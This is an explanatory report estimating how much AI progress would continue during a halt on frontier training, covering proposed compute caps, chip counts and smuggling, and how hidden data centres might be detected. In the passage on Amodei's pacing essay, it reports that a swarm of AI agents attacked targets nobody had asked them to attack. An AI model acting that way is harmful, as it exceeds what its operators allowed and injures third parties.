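# How much AI progress would continue during a halt on frontier training

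## What a training halt would stop and what counts as leakage

A training halt is a binding stop on training general-purpose AI models above a stated level of computing or capability. In training, a developer feeds vast amounts of data through a neural network and adjusts its billions of internal numbers, the weights, until the network does its tasks well. Anyone who holds the weights can then copy the model and run it as often as their computers allow, so a halt would leave existing systems in use. People could keep writing software with the best model made before the halt (the "frozen frontier"), but developers could not lawfully train a much larger successor.

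Researchers have drafted proposals for such halts since 2023, mostly because they fear that companies will soon build AI far more capable than any human and lose control of it. No government has adopted one. The researchers largely concede that some progress would continue under any of these proposals. A country could refuse to join or run a secret project, and researchers anywhere could find ways to get a better model out of the same chips. Leakage is the progress that continues during a halt, as a share of the progress that would have happened without one.

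### What makes AI models improve

Developers get better models mainly from more computing work, better algorithms and better data.

Computing work, or compute, is the easiest to measure. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a training run's size is its total FLOP. The totals have 24 zeros or more, so people write them as powers of ten, where each step up in the exponent means ten times as much work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24.

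Algorithms are the methods used to build and train a model, including the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and the way thousands of chips share the work. A better method reaches the same ability with less compute. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of about threefold a year, at which a model that needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP would need only 10^24 two years later. That rate is an average, and the gains can come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

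Data means the text, code and worked problems from which a model learns. Cleaner selections, and examples that other AI models have written, also raise what a run yields. Algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given quantity of compute buys, rises with both better algorithms and better data. Multiplying compute (C) by algorithmic efficiency (A) gives effective compute (E):

$$E = C \times A$$

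A developer who uses four times the compute with a method three times as efficient raises effective compute twelvefold. The resulting model should be about as good as one trained by the old method with twelve times the compute.

Both factors depend on people and experiments. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, list the inputs to AI development as training compute, compute for experiments, and human or automated labour. They argue that any slowdown must either cut one of these inputs or make developers use them less efficiently. In their example of how an AI company might divide its compute, 64% goes to capabilities research and development and 19% to serving customers. The research share includes experiments and data generation as well as large training runs, so a ban on large runs alone would leave the smaller work untouched.

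### Why the proposals regulate chips first

Chips are the part of this process that inspectors can count, because they are expensive and specialised and a frontier developer needs thousands of them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments that monitored those few companies' plants would see almost every new AI chip. New algorithms would be harder to track, because one may be short enough for a person to memorise and take elsewhere.

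Before a model is trained, nobody can reliably predict what it will be able to do, but a regulator can calculate the run's FLOP from the number of chips and the days they will run, and refuse permission. Scher and colleagues consider this early intervention essential, because once a dangerous model exists, the authorities have to control its use as well as its training, which takes more intrusive inspection.

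The drawback is that FLOP are only a proxy for capability, and a less accurate one as methods improve. A fixed limit allows stronger models every year, so Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the threshold has to fall over time. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on AI algorithms. They grant that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on compute alone would let capabilities grow through better algorithms. They would enforce this through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, which they think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

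### The main proposals and their limits

Proposals for a global cap predate most of the current drafts. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a ban above 10^24 FLOP, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT. Scher and colleagues chose the same number in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. By then the cap was much stricter in effect, because DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B had been trained with more compute than it would allow. They defend the low figure by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system.

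Their draft is the most detailed of the group. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body that monitors chips. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and could use only techniques from an official list, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. To prevent developers from continuing to train an old model and calling it an update, the draft counts all further training of existing models as post-training and bans it above 10^23 FLOP, about 2% of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B.

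A hardware rule backs up the FLOP limits by barring anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is any quantity of chips that together compute as fast as one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues rate each H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, so sixteen running nonstop would complete 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to complete 10^24. The rule thus makes an illegal run on unregistered chips very slow, unless someone links many such clusters.

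Other proposals set the limit higher. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that acts on chips, clusters and supply chains. Koopmanschap and Barten list its limit as 10^25 FLOP and that of *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) as 10^27. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) sets the same 10^27 limit and also caps how fast a finished model may run. Speed caps can restrict gains that training limits miss, because a model can give better answers when its operator lets it compute for longer.

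| Proposal | Ban on training above | Approval, licence or reporting above | Further limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Post-training ban above 10^23 FLOP; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP per second, regulation above 10^17; licence for changes that make an existing model more capable |
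| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP per second, reporting above 10^18 |

The loosest ban's compute threshold is 1,000 times the strictest's. If algorithmic progress continued at its historical rate of threefold a year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train now would take 10^24 in a little over six years. The threshold also determines how much developers could legally scale up training. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is 200 times the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B, which leaves licensed developers considerable room, whereas the MIRI draft would prohibit anyone from training even that model again from scratch.

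*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes scenarios of AI development, describes "Plan A", in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The nonprofit presents the plan primarily as a recommendation and does not expect governments to follow it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who helped with some of the writing, the two governments would take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them into data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect. The planners expect 98.5% of existing chips to be found, and they model a secret project that runs on the rest.

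*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) describes a plan that includes a temporary worldwide stop to all new training runs while the parties negotiate. Training then resumes in the monitored data centres, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise in step. In the mid-2030s they stop again, when AI is about as capable as the most gifted humans, and use those systems to work on making AI safe. Developers would have to publish their research. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Axios that this meant "everything but the model weights" (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026).

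The AI Futures Project uses the name Plan S for a full stop, and Larsen and Dean cite MIRI's agreement as the example. Supporters of Plan S and the AI Futures Project differ mainly over how long a treaty can last. The AI Futures Project thinks that even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within a decade or so and set off another race, so the parties should use the calm years to build better systems carefully. It accepts that Plan S is the better choice if the deal is stable and more capable AI would add more danger than help. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the AI 2040 scenario explains at length how governments would see each other's use of chips but gives no procedure for setting the limits.

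### Where things stood in late 2026

No binding halt on AI training was in force anywhere in early December 2026. The public debate was about "pacing", a milder idea. In late July, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets pacing as control over when AI systems above a given capability level appear in a given jurisdiction.

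In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the call in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with an employee's access, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek terms with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

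Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the essay within days. Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators too, according to White (2026, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported independent evaluators but wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, accused American companies of fearmongering, and China had no plans to slow down. Stokel-Walker (2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*) observed that Amodei's fellow executives had not helped work out the details. Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) doubted that the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public.

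Governments had achieved less. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported one concrete result on AI, an agreement to continue a dialogue and discuss a way of notifying each other of incidents. In August 2025, the United Nations had set up a scientific panel and a forum on AI governance to assess evidence and build agreement among countries. In November 2026, the Russian newspaper Kommersant ran the headline *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* ("Five-year cycle of AI safety talks brought no progress").

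Amodei (2026), a well-known advocate of slowing down, opposed a halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The essay outlined a law that would require risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate" but agreed that a federal law should leave states free to go further.

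Larsen and Dean made a more measurable proposal the same month. Companies would publish audited figures on their chip use and limit capabilities research to 15% of the total. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year. They do not think a year is enough, and would use it to prepare Plan A or Plan S.

No halt on frontier training has ever taken effect, so nobody has observed leakage from one. Every estimate of leakage relies on past trends in chips and algorithms, on modeling, or on comparisons with arms control.

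### How to measure leakage

Effective compute grows by multiplication, so the sensible comparison is between growth rates. Let E₀ be the effective compute of the best model when the halt begins. After T years, let E_halt be that of the best model then in existence, and E_normal that of the best model that would have existed without the halt. Leakage is then:

$$L = \frac{\ln(E_{halt}/E_0)}{\ln(E_{normal}/E_0)}$$

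Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute normally grows tenfold a year but takes five years to grow tenfold during a halt. Each year of the halt then brings a fifth of a year's ordinary progress, so leakage is 20%. With leakage L, a halt of T years delays progress by (1 − L) × T years, so a five-year halt delays it by four years. Dividing the level of effective compute with the halt by the level without it would be misleading. After five years, a model would have 10 times the starting effective compute with the halt and 100,000 times without it, a ratio of 0.01%, and that ratio would keep shrinking even though the halt leaked at a constant rate.

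Logarithms also turn the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency into a sum, so if a halt froze compute completely but did nothing about algorithms, its leakage would equal algorithms' share of normal growth. The case for restricting research rests on this arithmetic.

Leakage as defined here includes lawful progress as well as cheating. A licensed run at 10^26 FLOP under Aguirre's rules adds to leakage if it yields a model better than the frozen frontier, and so does a published algorithm that improves runs below the limit. The baseline, E_normal, is a matter of judgement. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. If that acceleration would have continued without a halt, E_normal is larger than a steady trend would suggest, and the same progress in a secret laboratory is a smaller share of it.

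Effective compute is also an imperfect measure of what models can do. It accounts for better training methods but captures little of the ability a model gains by computing longer over each answer. It would also be of little use if researchers found an approach to AI that needed few chips. Scher and colleagues worry about both possibilities, and they claim only that their limits would suffice if governments adopted them at once.

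### Passing the frontier and catching up with it

Only progress beyond the frozen frontier counts as leakage in the formula above, because E_halt refers to the best model anywhere. People arguing about halts often confuse this with progress by those who are behind and catching up. Leakage could be zero for years while a dozen countries caught up with the best model that existed when the halt began.

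If an actor's effective compute is smaller than a halted leader's by a factor of G and grows by a factor of r each year, the actor catches up after ln G / ln r years. An actor 100 times behind with tenfold annual growth would take two years. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They add that the time from the current frontier to superintelligence is unclear, so their estimate doesn't show how soon a rival would reach superintelligence.

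Followers also have help that leaders lack. They can use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities, and they can copy or steal methods that already work. Lifland and colleagues expect a slowdown within the United States to slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. Once a follower reaches the frozen frontier, it has nothing left to copy, so its earlier speed is a poor guide to its later speed.

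People who fear a loss of control over superintelligence care most about whether anyone gets past the frontier. Catching up to it matters more for misuse, the military balance, and the number of actors who could race ahead if the agreement broke down.

Progress during a halt could come from chips that inspectors never count and secret state projects that use them, from countries outside the agreement, or from military and national-security exemptions. Developers might keep their runs just under the limit, build a stronger model out of many small ones, or spread one run across many small sites. Algorithmic research would make every run that still took place more productive, and specialised models might fall outside a ban on general-purpose ones. These channels overlap, since a secret project would use both hidden chips and published algorithms, so adding them up would count some of the progress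 twice.

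## How many AI chips would escape the count

A halt would begin with an inventory of the world's AI chips, and someone could use any chip missing from it to train models without the inspectors knowing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates who owns the world's chips from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage, and its figures are the best public guide to how complete the inventory might be. Koopmanschap and Barten start from its estimate of 20.2 million chips. Identified companies outside China own 15.7 million of these, Chinese customers own 1.12 million, and a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners holds the other 3.36 million. Epoch AI had located the buildings that house just 15% of the total, though it had looked only for large sites.

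### How good the public count is

Koopmanschap and Barten call all of these "chips", but the unit is almost certainly the H100-equivalent. China's 1.12 million is 5.5% of their total, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated Chinese customers' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5%. The difference between chips and H100-equivalents matters little at this scale, because the number of physical chips shipped by late 2025 was also roughly 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

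These ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, and the stock has grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. At that rate, the stock would pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the chips it makes with Google, which is a tenth of the total stock at the end of 2025.

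Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips without tracking individual chips to their buyers. For Nvidia, which supplies about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, it starts from the company's revenue and divides this among customers. It bases the division on Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre sales, and on analysts' estimates of each one's share. It then adjusts the results. For example, it raised Meta's share for 2025 from about 11% to 13% because the lower figure did not fit the growth in Meta's capital spending.

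Epoch AI calculates the number of chips with no known owner by subtracting one set of estimates from another, so errors in either set carry over into the result. Most of the uncertainty ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from the "Other" category, which had inflated both that category and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million would also stay unaccounted for after further tracing, and they treat this as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Because Epoch AI's error was about as large as this bound, the bound probably reflects the limits of public data more than any real hidden stock.

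Most of the "other" owners hold their chips openly. They include CoreWeave (a cloud company with 850 megawatts of active data centres), dozens of smaller AI clouds, companies that buy chips for their own use, and American national laboratories. Government-backed "sovereign AI" projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and companies appear to own most of those chips. Inspectors with legal powers could ask these owners what they have and check the answers against the sellers' invoices. Chips would be harder to count if their invoices gave the wrong destination.

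### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smuggling despite those rules is the closest precedent for chips that would evade a treaty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's, and it is about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

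Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. Its supply-side estimate adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have been diverted, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of them come from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that was redirecting them to China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites.

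Epoch AI then discounted these allegations, many of which no court has tested, and scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling, a rate partly inspired by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The detection rate contributes more uncertainty to the supply-side figure than any other assumption. The result was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

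On the demand side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (between about 200 and 12,000). It added an allowance for chips that buyers import without a dealer, and reached an estimate of 700,000 chips. The combined estimate gives more weight to the supply-side result, because indictments contain specific quantities.

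Other researchers have published lower estimates whose ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security in Washington, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The overlap is weaker confirmation because the estimates aren't independent. Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's figure, and Epoch AI used much of Grunewald and Fist's method for the demand side of its estimate.

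Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* interprets the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that would be about 170,000 H100-equivalents from Malaysia alone.

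A search through individual documents finds far less. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 more restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of larger contracts. Kondi also found that the ultimate owners of Megaspeed, whose imports totaled $4.6 billion, may have ties to China. Kondi concludes that the findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since they include only chips that the available records explicitly mention.

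The Chinese government could find many of the smuggled chips during a halt if it meant to comply. Chinese law does not forbid their sale, and the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors advertising them online in 2024. If the government meant to cheat, it would value these chips because the seller's records trace them only as far as a front company abroad. It would first have to gather them, though, since many are scattered. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

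### Rented, home-made and uncounted chips

Chinese companies also rent computing power in data centres abroad, which American rules generally allow. Epoch AI counts those chips under the cloud company that owns them, not in China's total. Inspectors would probably find the chips, which sit in commercial buildings with known owners, but they could easily miss who was using them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government needs something like a "know your customer" scheme, which requires sellers to identify their clients.

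China's own production is easier to estimate because it is small. Huawei, its main AI chip designer, accounted for roughly 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI attributes the shortfall mainly to a lack of high-bandwidth memory. It estimates that Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese-made memory. Even so, by April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China. American sellers have no records of Huawei's chips, so outsiders would depend on inspections inside China to count them.

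Estimates of China's total share vary with the method. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put it at 15% of the computing performance in its dataset. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate of October 2026, which includes Chinese-made chips, is about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022. Adding Epoch AI's central smuggling figure to its ownership figure gives about 9%, which fits the customs data fairly well.

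Some chips fall outside the count by design. Epoch AI tracks only the five largest designers of AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics cards, which people buy mainly for games but can also use for AI. The MIRI draft would also leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored.

### Two guesses at what would stay hidden

Astral Codex Ten explains why Plan A assumes governments would find 98.5% of existing chips. Most chips sit in data centres the size of small cities that use the output of entire power plants, and governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. With a world stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the 1.5% they missed would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

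The plan, however, applies the percentage to each country's own chips, because each side worries about what the other has hidden. At the end of 2025 China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips at Epoch AI's central estimate, and 1.5% of that is 27,000. To leave no more than that hidden, inspectors would have to find 96% of the smuggled chips, even if they found every legally bought and Chinese-made one. Customer records are least useful for finding smuggled chips, so the 98.5% figure looks optimistic for China unless its government helps.

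If a fixed percentage of chips is hidden, the number hidden is also larger the later a halt begins. Plan A's deal comes in 2029. If the world's stock doubled each year until the end of 2028, which is slower than its recent growth, it would reach about 160 million chips, and 1.5% of that would be 2.4 million.

Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft, guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape the count, but warns that nobody knows. The guess reflects Scher's judgement of how well supplier audits, inspections, satellite and power data, and whistleblowers would work together. It allows for owners who hide chips before an agreement starts and for people who pool gaming cards. The range is 0.05% to 2.5% of the stock at the end of 2025.

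The top of Scher's range is lower than Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips alone, so Scher's guess holds only if inspectors, intelligence agencies or the Chinese authorities find a large share of those chips. For a halt that began at the end of 2025, a reasonable plan would assume a few hundred thousand uncounted chips if China were reluctant to cooperate, and tens of thousands if it cooperated. The stock of AI chips has more than doubled since then, and both figures should rise with it.

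### What would shrink or refill the hidden stock

Hidden chips would gradually fail, but the rate is uncertain. Epoch AI says AI hardware generally lasts several years but calls the exact lifetime "a matter of controversy", and it does not subtract retired chips from its sales totals. Scher expects failures to reduce the unmonitored stock over time but knows of no good estimate of how fast.

If a fraction f of the working chips fails each year, a fraction (1 − f)^T of the original chips still works after T years. After a decade, about 60% would still work at a failure rate of 5% a year, and about 11% at 20%. These rates are illustrative, but they show that the range of plausible outcomes is much wider for a halt meant to last ten years than for one meant to last two.

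Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, but this may understate how long a secret project would use its chips. Developers stop using old chips at the frontier because newer ones do more work per dollar and per watt. A secret project with no access to new chips would not have that reason to retire working ones. Most of its chips would also be new at the start, because shipments have grown so fast that the last two years' make up most of the stock.

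Better training methods could outweigh the loss of chips to failure. If a secret project's chip stock shrank by 20% each year while algorithmic efficiency tripled, its effective compute would still grow 2.4-fold a year. Chip failure therefore limits such a project much more if researchers have also stopped finding better methods.

New chips could refill the stock, but they would be easier to track because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that tracks every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled facility. Governments would by default refuse transfers anywhere else, and would halt production at any plant inspectors could not track. If this worked, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

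Secret factories are not a realistic source of frontier chips today. Just one of the ASML machines they would need weighs 165 tons. Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret factories to become feasible as dangerous AI needs less compute, but they say the factories would still be larger and easier to find than the hidden data centres using their chips.

Small losses of chips from legal factories could matter more. A stock of 20 million H100-equivalents that grows to 2.6 times its size in a year gains more than 30 million. If production continued at that pace during a halt and 1% of the new chips were diverted to hidden sites, those sites would gain over 300,000 a year, as many as Plan A's percentage would have left hidden worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate is that about 3% of the world's stock ended up in China illegally under export controls, although no system tracked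 those chips from the factory. The MIRI draft and the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues both include caps on chip production, which would reduce these losses.

### From hidden chips to training runs

The number of hidden chips determines how large a model a secret developer could train. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for such calculations. Suppose that half of this goes into useful training, with the rest lost to faults, idle time and waiting for data from other chips. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so N hidden H100-equivalents yield:

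$$\text{FLOP per year} = N \times 10^{15} \times 0.5 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx N \times 1.6 \times 10^{22}$$

For comparison, the largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is that of xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Where the number comes from | FLOP in one year | Time to match Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Low end of Scher's guess | 1.6 × 10^26 | 3.2 years |
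| 27,000 | 1.5% of China's chips, end of 2025 | 4.3 × 10^26 | 14 months |
| 100,000 | Round number for comparison | 1.6 × 10^27 | 116 days |
| 300,000 | 1.5% of the world's chips, end of 2025 | 4.7 × 10^27 | 39 days |
| 500,000 | High end of Scher's guess | 8 × 10^27 | 23 days |
| 660,000 | Epoch AI's central estimate of chips smuggled to China | 1.0 × 10^28 | 18 days |

Even the smallest of these stocks, 10,000 H100-equivalents, would reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the MIRI draft, the strictest proposed limit, in a little over two days. The same chips would need more than six years to reach the 10^27 FLOP limit of Miotti and colleagues, while 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about seven weeks.

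A secret project could break a training limit much more easily than it could pass the frontier. Compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued from xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, the largest runs of December 2026 would use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A secret project would need about 320,000 H100-equivalents to complete a run that size in a year. With 10,000, it would need more than 30 years at today's efficiency. Scher's range therefore includes both a project that could not realistically match the frozen frontier through computing power alone and one that could do so within eight months.

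The table could understate what hidden chips can do. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and need less work per operation. Major developers now widely train with 8-bit numbers, and if a secret project did the same, every annual total in the table could roughly double.

It is more likely to overstate them in another respect, because it assumes that one developer controls all the hidden chips, can run them together and uses them only for a single training run. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are spread among many buyers, and a project would also need some of its chips for experiments. If a project assembled only a tenth of the smuggled chips and used half of those for its main run, that run would have 33,000 H100-equivalents and take almost a year to match Grok 4.

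## Secret state projects and the chances of finding them

Hidden chips are of little use until someone gathers, powers and cools them, and a working data centre is harder to hide than the chips alone. Nearly all the electricity it uses becomes heat, so it needs cooling equipment in proportion to the number of chips. Its operator must also buy the hardware and hire staff. Other governments could therefore look for cooling equipment, power use, hardware purchases and hiring.

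### What gives a data centre away

Cooling equipment is the easiest sign of a large data center to see from above. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group finds large sites through news reports and satellite images, then uses building permits and company disclosures to estimate each site's power and chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts one Google site in Nebraska at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts (MW), based partly on its cooling equipment. Satellites can also photograph the heat itself, as one run by the British company SatVu did at a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*.

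Analysts already knew where these sites were. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also covered known sites, comparing images of xAI's Colossus in Memphis and a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the milestones their owners had announced. To find an unannounced site, analysts would have to pick it out from all the other buildings in a country, which is harder for smaller sites.

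According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat, which its operator would normally remove with rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips need a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Among American commercial buildings, 3% of those up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so an array of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building looks odd. Smaller sites would lack this clue, because cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW.

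| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling visible from outside | Data centres worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

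Electricity records can help investigators look for a secret data centre, but many other sites have similar power use. A data centre draws a steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the United States alone has at least 137 such mines. For a data centre drawing only 0.1 MW, there are millions of lookalikes. Investigators also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a government hiding its own project would be very unlikely to allow. Seismic and acoustic sensors could help confirm a suspected underground site, but only if someone places them nearby.

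Purchase records can help reveal a secret project even if its building is small. Kondi traced restricted chips through Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers without access to the sites. Such records often identify the buyer but not the location. Staff can also reveal a project, but fewer people know about a smaller site.

### The 10-megawatt line

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods would find most sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, if nobody tried to hide them. Below that size, detection becomes much harder. They could not rule out a state hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

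The 10 MW figure comes from a single test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It identified every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed the four smaller ones, at 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Four misses are weak evidence that the program can't detect small sites, because one that detects half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on one analysis of public images, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

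False alarms matter as much as misses in a real search. Suppose a program scanned a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand. Inspectors would have a thousand false leads to check and would need other evidence, such as power use or purchases, to decide which to visit first. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend combining several kinds of evidence, since a building that looks ordinary from above may still use an unusual amount of electricity.

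A later halt would also probably let anyone hiding chips fit more computing power into a site that draws the same amount of electricity. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or about 0.44 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.2 kW today. At that efficiency, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 8,000 at Omaha's current efficiency.

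### Plan A's secret project

The most detailed public model of a secret AI project is "Covert AI Projects", a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the 2029 deal, and that both China's concealment and America's enforcement are competent. It estimates that China could then obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) before the United States had unambiguous evidence of cheating.

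In the scenario's branch about a Chinese project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The plan assumes that inspectors miss 1.5% of each country's chips. The project's stock would match that assumption if China then held about 33 million H100-equivalents, a sixth of the world's total.

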